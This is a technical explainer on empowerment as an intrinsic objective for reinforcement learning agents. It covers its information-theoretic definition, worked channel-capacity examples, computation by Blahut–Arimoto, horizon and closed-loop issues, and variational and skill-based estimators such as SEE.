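# Empowerment as an objective for agents that do not yet know their goals

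## Acting before the task is known

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent can have over its own future. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a robot, a computer program or a person. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, so its unit is the bit. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as something for an agent to pursue when it has no particular goal. Researchers have since used it in reinforcement learning, developmental psychology and the design of machines that help people.

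A robot that has finished one job and does not yet know the next can move, recharge, pick up a tool or test its joints, and some of these actions will turn out to matter. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) ask where an agent should go if it is told that a task is coming, but not which one. Doing nothing is sometimes a bad choice. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) describe a robot whose present job leaves one joint unused. The joint can weaken without any visible sign, and if the robot waits for a job that needs the joint, little time remains to recover.

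### States, rewards and a late announcement

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an action and moves to a new state, which often depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

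A reward is a number that scores a single step, and a reward function fixes that number for every state and action. The return adds the rewards up over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to the return.

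In the textbook problem, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under a single reward function. Nguyen and Huynh's formal version has many possible tasks, each with its own reward function, and a task distribution that gives the probability of each. The agent learns which task it has only when the task is announced. Until then it can gather experience and prepare, but it has no reward to follow.

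Nguyen and Huynh study hidden faults in machines, and their agent has a list of candidate tasks. An agent that has such a list and knows how probable each task is could in principle calculate the best return available on every task from every state, then wait where the average is highest. That takes a great deal of knowledge and computation. Empowerment is for an agent that has neither the list nor the probabilities and knows only how its actions affect its surroundings.

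### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory do most of the work. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. For an outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*), and an outcome that is certain has none.

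Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It is the uncertainty about Y minus whatever uncertainty remains once X is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, imagine a child with two new toys, one that lights up when the child presses a button and one that flickers at random. If the child is equally likely to press or not, and each toy is lit half the time, each light has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between button and light is this entropy minus the uncertainty that remains once the button's state is known. For the first toy, the button fully determines the light, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the second, the button has no effect, so it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the first toy were faulty and its light matched the button only nine times in ten, the mutual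 information would be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so a ten per cent error rate removes nearly half the information.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the two terms of the formula as variety and controllability. The first term is large when many different outcomes occur. Subtracting the second penalises outcomes that the agent's actions do not determine, so an agent scores well only if its outcomes are both varied and under its control.

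Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries exactly as much information about Y as Y carries about X, whichever causes the other. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its turns reveal exactly which room it was in but have no influence on the room. Empowerment therefore includes only the information that passes from actions the agent is free to choose to the states that follow. It is the maximum of that information over all possible ways of choosing the actions.

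### One motive for many ends

Engineers commonly tell an adaptive system what to prefer by writing a utility function, a formula that scores situations. They write a new one for each system and job, which Klyubin and colleagues wanted to avoid. Homeostasis, the way organisms hold body temperature or blood sugar within limits, is only a partial alternative because the mechanism is general but the variables to regulate differ from one kind of organism to the next.

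Evolution cannot prepare an animal for everything either. In *Empowerment*, a second 2005 paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argued that death gives too little feedback to shape behaviour in detail, because populations are finite and often very small. An animal would do better with a signal that it could read from its present situation and that usually pointed towards survival.

The idea of empowerment came from a pattern across very different cases. A bacterium surrounded by sugar can live longer and so reach more places. High status in the group gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. Money lets a person do more things. Strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly when players understood the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) adds health and the leadership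 of a gang. Each of these is useful for many goals, so it is sensible to want them before settling on one. Counting the available actions would not capture this, because a hundred actions that all lead to the same result give no control.

In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call the common element "preparedness". Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing their whole lives with and without one. The survey treats an agent's options as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for prospective fitness, meaning future survival and reproduction, which nobody can measure yet. Pain is a similar proxy, since a burnt animal pulls back from the fire without considering its chances of dying.

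Salge and colleagues want such a stand-in to be local, so that the agent can compute it from what it knows about its immediate surroundings; universal, so that the same formula applies to a bacterium and a robot; and independent of any task. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave it a modest role, as a guide for situations in which an organism has no more specific drive yet. If following it regularly helped in some situation, a specialised drive might later take over.

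This argument relies on examples from people who already know how they turn out. People want a corkscrew, for example, because they expect to open wine bottles, so their judgement already assumes a task distribution. An equally versatile tool for something nobody needs to do would not seem worth keeping. Empowerment is the same whatever the task distribution, so it can be used when the tasks are unknown, but it can also favor abilities that those tasks don't require.

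In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues say that the work so far does not settle their hypotheses. They note a clear case against using empowerment when the desired goal is a state with few options, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there. They leave open when empowerment helps with a "later to be specified task".

Being in control, in the sense of having options, is also different from exerting control by using them. Ji and colleagues compare a hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, with every trail still available, to one who picks a trail and walks down it. Counting the trails cannot show whether any of them leads where the hiker will later need to be.

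### Control is not curiosity

Psychologists call a motive intrinsic when it drives an activity for its own sake. Curiosity is one example, and researchers have built several versions of it into machines. Novelty seeking rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, and information gain rewards it for observations that improve its model of the world. Both depend on what the agent has already seen, and both can fail on a "noisy TV", a source of endless static that is always new and never becomes predictable. Empowerment scores the agent's current state by what the agent could do from there, rather than by surprise or learning. Salge and colleagues point out that this gives the agent a reason to act even when there is nothing left to learn. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a child who finds that moving a stick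 moves whatever it touches, and who can later use the stick to fetch a toy that is out of reach. The static on the television gives an agent no such control. But Belikov notes that empowerment has a similar trap, in which an agent spends all its time flipping a switch with many settings because the switch responds reliably.

Mantiuk and colleagues compared these motives in a small simulated grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice to learn its unpredictable behaviour and often slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, but it stayed where it started. This may be partly because it was set up to count only the effect of its next action, so it had no reason to value a larger space further away. An agent that added the two rewards together saw most of the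 grid and avoided the ice once it had recognised it as uncontrollable.

In a second simulation, closer to the problem of the unknown task, agents learned a model of the world from images without any outside reward, then faced new layouts that had one. Novelty and information gain prepared them better for predictable worlds, while empowerment prepared them better for worlds with random changes. Combining empowerment with information gain generally worked at least as well as using either alone. The two kinds of motive therefore seem complementary, and they may have a natural order. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) tracked adults, children and software agents in a Minecraft-like game. The variety of states they visited rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. However, the paper sums empowerment over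 all the states a player has experienced, so some of that rise would come from playing time alone.

### Three positions, four colours

This small example compares the different measures of readiness. The four possible outcomes are red, blue, green and yellow. The agent waits at one of three positions, each with its own set of buttons, and presses one button.

| Position | Buttons | Result of pressing a button |
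|---|---|---|
| A | Two: red, blue | Its own colour, without fail |
| B | Four: red, blue, green, yellow | Its own colour, without fail |
| C | Four: red, blue, green, yellow | Its own colour with probability 0.7, each other colour with probability 0.1 |

The position is the agent's state, the press is its action and the colour is the state that follows. A task is a reward function over colours. The simplest tasks give a reward of 1 for one colour and 0 for the rest, so "make green" is one task and "make red" is another. The agent must choose its position before it learns the task, and can press its button afterwards.

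At B the agent can reliably make any of the four colours, so for tasks this simple, waiting there is never worse than waiting at A or C. A and C are harder to rank. At A the agent can reliably make red or blue but cannot make green or yellow. At C it can try for any colour but will sometimes miss. A is the better place to wait if the task is almost sure to be red, and C is better if it is almost sure to be green. An agent that knows nothing about the tasks needs some other way to weigh two reliable outcomes against four unreliable ones.

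## Empowerment defined: how much an agent's actions can shape its future

Choosing between positions A and C is like choosing between two telegraph lines, one with two clear signals and the other with four that the receiver often confuses. Information theory compares such lines by treating each as a channel, which it describes by the probability p(y|x) that the receiver gets y when the sender transmits x. The mutual information between the two ends also depends on how often the sender uses each signal. Even a perfect line carries nothing if the sender always transmits the same one. Channel capacity removes this dependence by assuming the best possible use of the line:

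C = max I(X;Y), taken over all choices of p(x).

In the definition that Klyubin and colleagues gave in 2005, the agent is at both ends of the line. It sends a signal by acting and receives it later through its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(Aₜⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), taken over all choices of p(aₜⁿ).

The symbols mean the following:

- t is the present moment, and n is the horizon, the number of steps ahead at which the effect counts.
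- Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions that starts now, and aₜⁿ is one particular sequence.
- Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensor reads after the last action.
- p(aₜⁿ) is the probability of choosing each sequence. The maximum varies this and nothing else.

Dropping the time labels, the mutual information inside the maximum is

I(A;S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)],

where the sum runs over every sequence a and every reading s. The fraction compares how likely a reading is after one particular sequence with how likely it is overall. If the sequence makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. To compare two states of the world, a researcher works out p(s|a) from each of them and finds the capacity of each channel separately.

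### Why the formula takes a maximum

The probabilities p(s|a) depend on the agent's body and surroundings. The probabilities p(a) would normally depend on the agent's habits, but empowerment instead uses the p(a) that makes the actions carry the most information. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Two identical robots in the same spot have the same empowerment even if one is busy and the other never moves.

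Empowerment takes the maximum mutual information over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. Assuming that the agent uses every action equally often would be simpler and would also ignore its habits, but it can understate the agent's control over its future. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give an example with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks evenly, it almost always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, because the agent can choose freely between two states. The agent reaches this maximum by giving half the probability to the last action and sharing the other half among the other 99.

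### A box on a grid

In one of the first experiments, an agent on an infinite grid could step into any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it was, and it sensed its position. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but these end in only 61 different cells. The agent's five-step empowerment was therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it started.

Klyubin and colleagues then added a box and calculated the empowerment of every starting cell. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor registered the box's position.

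| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks some paths. In the worst positions, the agent can reach 58 cells instead of 61. A pushable box raises empowerment nearby, provided the agent can sense it. Two walks that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places, so they count as different outcomes, and the best positions offer about 221 outcomes. An agent guided by empowerment would avoid the fixed box and approach the pushable one, even though the formula is the same in both cases. The experiment does not show that moving the box is useful.

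### The capacities of A, B and C

The grid results are logarithms of a number of outcomes because nothing on the grid happens by chance. Once the agent has fixed its actions, no uncertainty about the result remains, so H(S|A) = 0 and the mutual information is just H(S), the entropy of the outcome. With k reachable outcomes, that entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each outcome and choosing evenly among those sequences. Without noise, then,

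E = log₂ k,

where k is the number of reachable states that the agent can tell apart. Position A has two reliable colours and an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Position B has four and an empowerment of 2 bits. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit.

Position C, with its 0.7 chance of the right colour and 0.1 chance of each other colour, needs the full formula. The uncertainty that remains after a press is

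H(S|A) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.357 bits.

All four buttons are equally noisy, so the agent cannot reduce this figure by favouring one of them. It can only make the colours as varied as possible. Pressing each button a quarter of the time does this, giving H(S) = 2 bits, the maximum for four colours. The empowerment of C is therefore 2 − 1.357 ≈ 0.64 bits.

B has the highest empowerment, followed by A and then C. Jung and colleagues describe the measure as the logarithm of the effective number of states that an agent can bring about. C's four unreliable colours are therefore equivalent to 2⁰·⁶⁴, or about 1.6, reliable ones. C would match A only if its buttons worked about 81 per cent of the time. Noise typically reduces empowerment this sharply. In *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Capdepuy (2010) considers a two-setting switch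 that gives the wrong result a quarter of the time. Its capacity is only 0.19 bits, against 1 bit for a perfect switch. A's empowerment also remains higher than C's even when the task is almost sure to be green.

### Finding the maximum when outcomes are noisy

C was easy because its buttons are alike. In most noisy worlds some actions are more reliable than others and their outcomes overlap, so the best choice of p(a) is not obvious. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972. It starts from a guess and improves it:

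1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall, p(s), when the agent chooses with these probabilities.
3. Score each sequence by how far its outcomes differ from the overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power of its score, then divide all the results by their total so that they add up to 1.
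5. Estimate the capacity as the average score under the current probabilities, with the scores recalculated for them. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate hardly changes.

In the example with 100 actions, every action starts with probability 0.01. The first state then has an overall probability of 0.99, so each of the 99 equivalent actions scores log₂ (1/0.99), or about 0.014. The odd action leads to a state with probability 0.01 and scores log₂ 100, or about 6.64. Step 4 multiplies the odd action's probability by 100 and each of the others by about 1.01. After the division, the odd action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the rest. Every action now scores exactly 1, so further rounds change nothing, and the capacity is 1 bit.

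The algorithm usually needs more rounds than this, and each round moves probability towards sequences with distinctive results. Salge and colleagues note that the starting guess must give every sequence a probability above zero, because multiplication can't raise a probability of zero.

The number of possible action sequences makes empowerment hard to compute. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences at five steps and nearly 9.8 million at ten. In Jung and colleagues' method for continuous worlds, the computation in each round grows with the square of that number, which at ten steps is close to 10¹⁴. They typically looked only three or five steps ahead. A world without noise needs much less computation, because a program can count the reachable states without listing every route to them.

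Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut, "impoverished empowerment". It keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most, then builds longer ones from the points where those end. Physical systems with continuous positions and speeds allow another. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, assume that the agent's pushes are small, so that the system responds in proportion to them. The channel then splits into independent directions, some of which respond more strongly than others, and a standard procedure called water-filling divides a fixed budget of effort among them. If direction i has sensitivity ρᵢ and receives effort σᵢ, the capacity is the largest possible value of

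½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ).

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The classical calculation does not require listing action sequences, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that the agent's pushes are small. It covers only small departures from the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing, a restriction that *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) removes. Other researchers train neural networks to estimate the information instead.

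### Randomness and missing knowledge

Suppose position C breaks down, so that every button produces each colour with probability 0.25. Like the toy that flickers at random, it then offers variety without control, and its empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0. A position where every button gives red also scores 0, because H(S) is zero there. Capdepuy points out that the two cases are equally hopeless for the agent, because no way of behaving does better than any other at any task. The definition is therefore right to give them the same score.

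Some worlds are random only to an agent that lacks a piece of information. Capdepuy gives an example that works like a lamp with two switches, one controlled by the agent and the other set by chance. The lamp is on when the switches differ. If the agent cannot see the second switch, it has no control over the lamp, because either setting of its own switch leaves the lamp on half the time. If it sees the second switch before acting, it has complete control, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Researchers who calculate empowerment state by state normally assume that the agent knows which state it is in, so they can overstate how much control an agent has when it does not know.

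### Control that the agent cannot sense

An agent may also have an effect that never reaches its sensors. In their second 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The same is true of pushing a box the agent cannot sense. Adding the box's position to the sensor raises the agent's empowerment by as much as 1.86 bits, even though the agent still cannot bring about any new state of the world.

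Leaving out invisible effects makes sense for a motive that an animal or robot has to work out for itself. But it makes empowerment a less satisfactory measure of influence, because an agent can do a great deal of good or harm that it never observes. It also makes the choice of sensor important. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes that choice in the formula as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count. A robot will value room to move if the designer selects its position, and something else if the designer selects the state of its gripper. The designer's choice therefore expresses a judgment about what matters, even though it doesn't specify a task.

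In a continuous world without noise, two slightly different pushes end in slightly different places, and each would count as a separate outcome. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their simulations to represent the limited resolution of real sensors and motors. The size of that noise affects how many bits of empowerment the agent has.

Making the senses and the actions as powerful as possible does not solve the problem. Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings, so its empowerment could not exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. They used simulated evolution to find the best set of moves for each of six places on a grid. With jumps of limited length, empowerment was 4 bits near the centre and 2.81 bits further out. With longer jumps, it reached 4 bits in all six places and gave the agent no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues use the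 name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for this loss of preference in an agent that can do anything from anywhere.

### Verdicts that change with the horizon

Jung and colleagues analyze a world with two actions and three states. In the third state, nothing the agent does has any effect, so empowerment there is zero at every horizon. Which of the other two states has higher empowerment depends on the horizon. One step ahead, the first state has 0.77 bits and the second has 1 bit. Two steps ahead, the first has 1.12 bits and the second still has 1, because two actions in a row give an agent in the first state some access to a third outcome. At five steps, the first is only slightly higher, with 1.01 bits. An agent that looks one step ahead would therefore prefer to wait in the second state, while an agent with the same body in the same world that looks two steps ahead would prefer the first.

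The effect also appears in larger worlds. Ji and colleagues studied a grid in which a narrow door joins two rooms. Instead of looking a fixed number of steps ahead, they looked a random number of steps ahead, with the average set by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.5, an average of one step, empowerment was high both at the door and in the middle of each room. At γ = 0.95, an average of 19 steps, the door stood out, because an agent there can quickly get deep into either room.

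Empowerment measured over a very short horizon misses most of the important differences between situations. Salge and colleagues remark that an agent in a small locked room can have the same one-step empowerment as one in an open field. A very long horizon can also make the differences disappear. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent with enough steps can reach every cell, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, wherever it starts. The useful horizons are in between. In the 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues tested, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze.

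The definition has no rule for choosing the horizon n. If the agent is preparing for an unknown task, a sensible horizon depends on how long the agent will have once the task is announced, which is a fact about the tasks. Empowerment needs no list of goals, but someone has to choose the horizon and the sensors, and both choices can change the ranking of states.

### Fixed plans and plans that react

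The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent picks all its actions in advance. In a closed loop, later actions can depend on what the agent has seen so far. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) illustrates the difference with a short route that an obstacle blocks on either the left or the right. An agent that can look before it turns will take the open side, but an agent with a fixed plan has to pick a side before it can look.

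A simple version of this route shows how much the distinction can matter. Suppose that each side is equally likely to be blocked, that the agent has one chance to turn, and that its final sensor reading records only whether it got through. If the agent must fix its plan in advance, it can reliably stay outside, but an attempt to get through works only half the time. The capacity of this channel is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits, which the agent reaches by attempting to get through 40 per cent of the time. If the agent can react, it can get through or stay outside at will, so its empowerment on the same route is 1 bit, about three times as much.

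Measuring a closed loop takes more care. Once the agent reacts to what it sees, its actions carry information about the world as well as the other way round, like the turns of the agent that always goes left in one room and right in another. Ordinary mutual information between the actions and the states would count both directions. The remedy is directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990 and Capdepuy brought into the study of empowerment:

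I(A→S) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁), summed over the steps i = 1 to n.

At each step, this quantity measures how much the actions so far reveal about the new state beyond what the earlier states already revealed. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use a result by Massey to split the total mutual information exactly into the flow from actions to observations and the flow from observations to actions. Only the first counts toward the agent's empowerment. They call the second its plasticity, the extent to which its observations shape its actions.

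Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any reactive policy could achieve. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that it is never below the open-loop value, because reactive policies include fixed action sequences. Their version also treats the whole series of states as the outcome, so two routes to the same place can be different outcomes. It therefore counts more as control than a version based only on the agent's final state, and values from the two are not directly comparable.

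In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected that closing the loop, by letting an agent respond to what it observes, would greatly increase the computation but make little difference in most scenarios. That expectation is reasonable in a mostly predictable world, because an agent that already knows what will happen learns nothing by looking. The blocked route example shows that it is wrong when an agent can wait to see how a random event turns out and then respond, as people often do.

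### Having control and using it

Capdepuy called the control an agent has "potential information flow" and the control it uses "actual information flow". Ji and colleagues call them potential and effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the quantity defined so far in this section, and "empowerment" on its own refers to it. Effective empowerment is the information that the agent's actual behaviour carries into its future states, calculated in the same way but without the maximum.

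At position B, potential empowerment is 2 bits whatever the agent does. An agent that always presses red has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, because its action never varies and so carries no information. If it presses red and blue equally often, it has 1 bit, and if it uses all four buttons equally often, it has the full 2 bits. An agent doesn't need goals to reach 2 bits. One that chooses buttons by rolling a four-sided die has the same effective empowerment as one that presses the right button for each of four equally common goals.

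Effective empowerment cannot exceed potential empowerment when both cover the same behaviours and outcomes. On the blocked route, an agent that looks before turning and gets through on half its trips has an effective empowerment of 1 bit. This exceeds the open-loop potential of 0.32 bits only because the open-loop figure leaves out looking before turning. It does not exceed the closed-loop potential, which is also 1 bit.

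Ji and colleagues use closed loops throughout. In place of action sequences they have skills, a set of policies with an index z that selects one of them, and they measure how much the index reveals about a later state S₊:

potential empowerment of s₀ = max I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀).

The maximum is taken over every possible set of skills and every way of choosing among them. Effective empowerment is the same information calculated for one particular set, with each skill equally likely to be chosen.

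Suppose that eight trails lead down from the hiker's peak to eight different valleys, and that the hiker can follow any of them reliably. Potential empowerment at the peak is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but a hiker who stays there or always takes the same trail has an effective empowerment of zero. A hiker who has learned all eight routes and picks among them evenly has an effective empowerment of 3 bits. Descending reduces the hiker's potential empowerment, because the hill is harder to climb than to descend, and a hiker at the bottom of one trail can no longer easily reach the other seven valleys.

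Maximising the two quantities therefore leads to different behaviour. An agent rewarded at every step with its potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, whereas one that maximises effective empowerment from the peak learns eight different ways down.

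## Agents trained to maximise their own empowerment

To climb to the peak and stay there, an agent needs an estimate of its potential empowerment at each place on the hill, and then a way of reaching the places where the estimate is high. These are two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other. The inner problem is to find the empowerment E(s) of a single state s, which already means searching over all the ways of behaving from that state. The outer problem is to find a policy that collects as much empowerment as possible over time, with E(s) in the place of a reward:

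maximise the expected value of E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

Once E(s) is known, training an agent to maximise it is ordinary reinforcement learning. But the training needs E(s) at every state the agent might visit, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it only in very small worlds. For an agent that sees through a camera, each possible image could be a separate state, and there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels.

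### Guessing the action from the outcome

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) replaced the enumeration with a neural network that predicts a sequence of actions from the states where it began and ended. If the network predicts the sequence well, the final state must contain information about the actions that led to it.

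The method relies on the symmetry of mutual information. For actions A from a given state and their outcome S′,

I(A;S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′).

The first term is easy, because the agent chooses the actions itself. The second is the uncertainty that a perfect guesser would still have after seeing the outcome. It is the average of −log₂ p(a|s′), where p(a|s′) is the true probability that sequence a came before outcome s′. The network has only its own guess, q(a|s′), and using q in place of p raises the average by

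Σ p(a,s′) log₂ [p(a|s′) / q(a|s′)].

This sum is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the guess matches the truth. Using the network's guess can therefore only make the remaining uncertainty look larger, which gives a lower bound:

I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s′).

If an agent at position C presses each of the four unreliable buttons equally often, the true mutual information is 0.64 bits. An untrained network gives every button a probability of 0.25 whatever the colour, so its bound is 2 − 2 = 0. A partly trained network that gives the matching button 0.4 and each of the others 0.2 has a bound of 0.38 bits. One that has learned the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.1, reaches 0.64. An overconfident network, with 0.97 on the matching button and 0.01 on each of the others,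 has a bound of −0.02, because three times in ten it gives the button that was pressed a probability of only 0.01. Apart from sampling error, no network's bound can exceed 0.64.

Training alternates between two steps. One step improves the network's guesses using only recorded experience, so nobody has to specify how the world responds to each action. The other step shifts the agent's choices towards sequences that the network can recognise, and includes a term that keeps those choices varied. Another part of the system learns to estimate empowerment directly from the picture.

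Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in worlds of at most 400 states. The estimated and exact values were highest in the same places, and in a world of two rooms their correlation was 1.00. For the outer problem, they used a simple rule in which the agent took whichever action led to the highest expected empowerment one step later, with a horizon of five actions. In one world, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door that the key opened. In others, the agent built a wall against flowing lava and fled from a predator. The agent received no reward for any of this, but the scenes were small and had few objects.

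*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation. Two networks learned to predict the next observation, but only one received the agent's action. The agent got a bonus on top of the task reward, equal to the amount by which knowing the action improved the prediction. In a world of three connected rooms, this agent needed about 670,000 steps on average to solve the task, compared with 330,000 for an agent with a curiosity bonus and 6.7 million for one without a bonus, counting failed runs as ten million. The agent with the empowerment bonus was faster than the curiosity agent in a second world, and there was no significant difference in a third. The bonus therefore seems about as useful as curiosity for exploring small grids. But it measures how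 much the agent's present actions affect what it observes next, so it is closer to effective than to potential empowerment.

Related estimators now have other uses. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) applies them before an agent has a task. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies them to software agents that browse and write code, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) applies them to machines that help people.

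### Skills that spread out from one place

A fixed list of actions is a poor description of what a walking robot can do, because it has to react to every stumble. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra therefore used skills instead of action sequences in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016). A later comparison of such methods, *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), sets out the training loop:

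1. Pick a skill z at the starting state s₀.
2. Follow that skill's policy until it ends, in some state s′.
3. Train a classifier to guess z from s₀ and s′.
4. Give the skill a reward of log q(z|s₀,s′) − log p(z), where q is the classifier's probability for the right skill and p is the probability with which the agent picked it.
5. Adjust the policy to earn more of this reward, and pick the successful skills more often.

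With eight equally likely skills, a skill that the classifier always identifies correctly receives a reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one that it can identify only by random guessing receives zero. The average reward is the same lower bound as before, with skills in place of action sequences. If two skills end in the same place, the classifier confuses them and both receive less reward, so training pushes them apart.

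*Variational Intrinsic Control* identifies a skill from only the last state it reaches, while another method, in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018), uses every state along the way. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that a preset number of skills limits the empowerment an agent can reach. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, use a tighter bound and learn a compact description of the world along with the skills. The reward also discourages exploration, because when a skill reaches a state that is new to the classifier, the classifier can't identify which skill led there and the agent gets less reward.

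Skill-discovery training raises the effective empowerment of a set of skills, but it does not favour places with high potential empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, notes that these methods generally start from a fixed state. Suppose the hiker starts in a valley, and one skill leads to the peak while another leads to a dead-end ravine. If the classifier recognises both skills equally well, both earn the same reward, even though the hiker has many options at the peak and almost none in the ravine.

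*Variational Intrinsic Control* already treated these as separate aims. It also observed that an agent must learn what it can do from a state before it can tell how empowered it is there, and that the method's estimate of control could guide the agent towards empowered states.

### Skills as a measure of where they start

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turned this possibility into SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), an algorithm that works in large worlds. SEE trains two policies together. The skill policy learns to do recognisably different things from a given state, which approximately solves the inner problem. The potential policy learns to reach states from which the skills work well, which is the outer problem.

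A skill in SEE is a direction, represented by a vector z of length 1. A neural network φ assigns every state a point on a learned map. The classifier then scores how well skill z explains a journey from s₀ to a later state s₊:

f = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / 0.1.

The score is high if the journey crossed the map in the direction z. Training the classifier adjusts φ so that the skill that produced a journey scores higher than many other skills picked at random. Subtracting the logarithm of the average of eᶠ over random skills from the score gives an estimate of log [q(z|s₀,s₊)/p(z)], the same reward as in the loop above.

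A value function, which predicts the discounted reward still to come, connects this reward to empowerment. For a skill z that starts in s₀, it is

V(s₀,z) = (1 − γ) × expected value of Σ γᵏ log [q(z|s₀,sₖ₊₁)/p(z)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1. They are also the probabilities of looking k + 1 steps ahead when the horizon is random, as it is in Ji and colleagues' definition of empowerment. The discounted total is therefore the average of the log ratio over a random future state, and averaging over skills as well gives the lower bound again:

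average of V(s₀,z) over z ≤ effective empowerment at s₀ ≤ potential empowerment at s₀.

The first gap closes as the classifier improves, and the second as the skills improve. The potential policy's reward at each state is the average of V over eight random skills, evaluated as if each skill started there. The agent can compute this reward without carrying out the skills.

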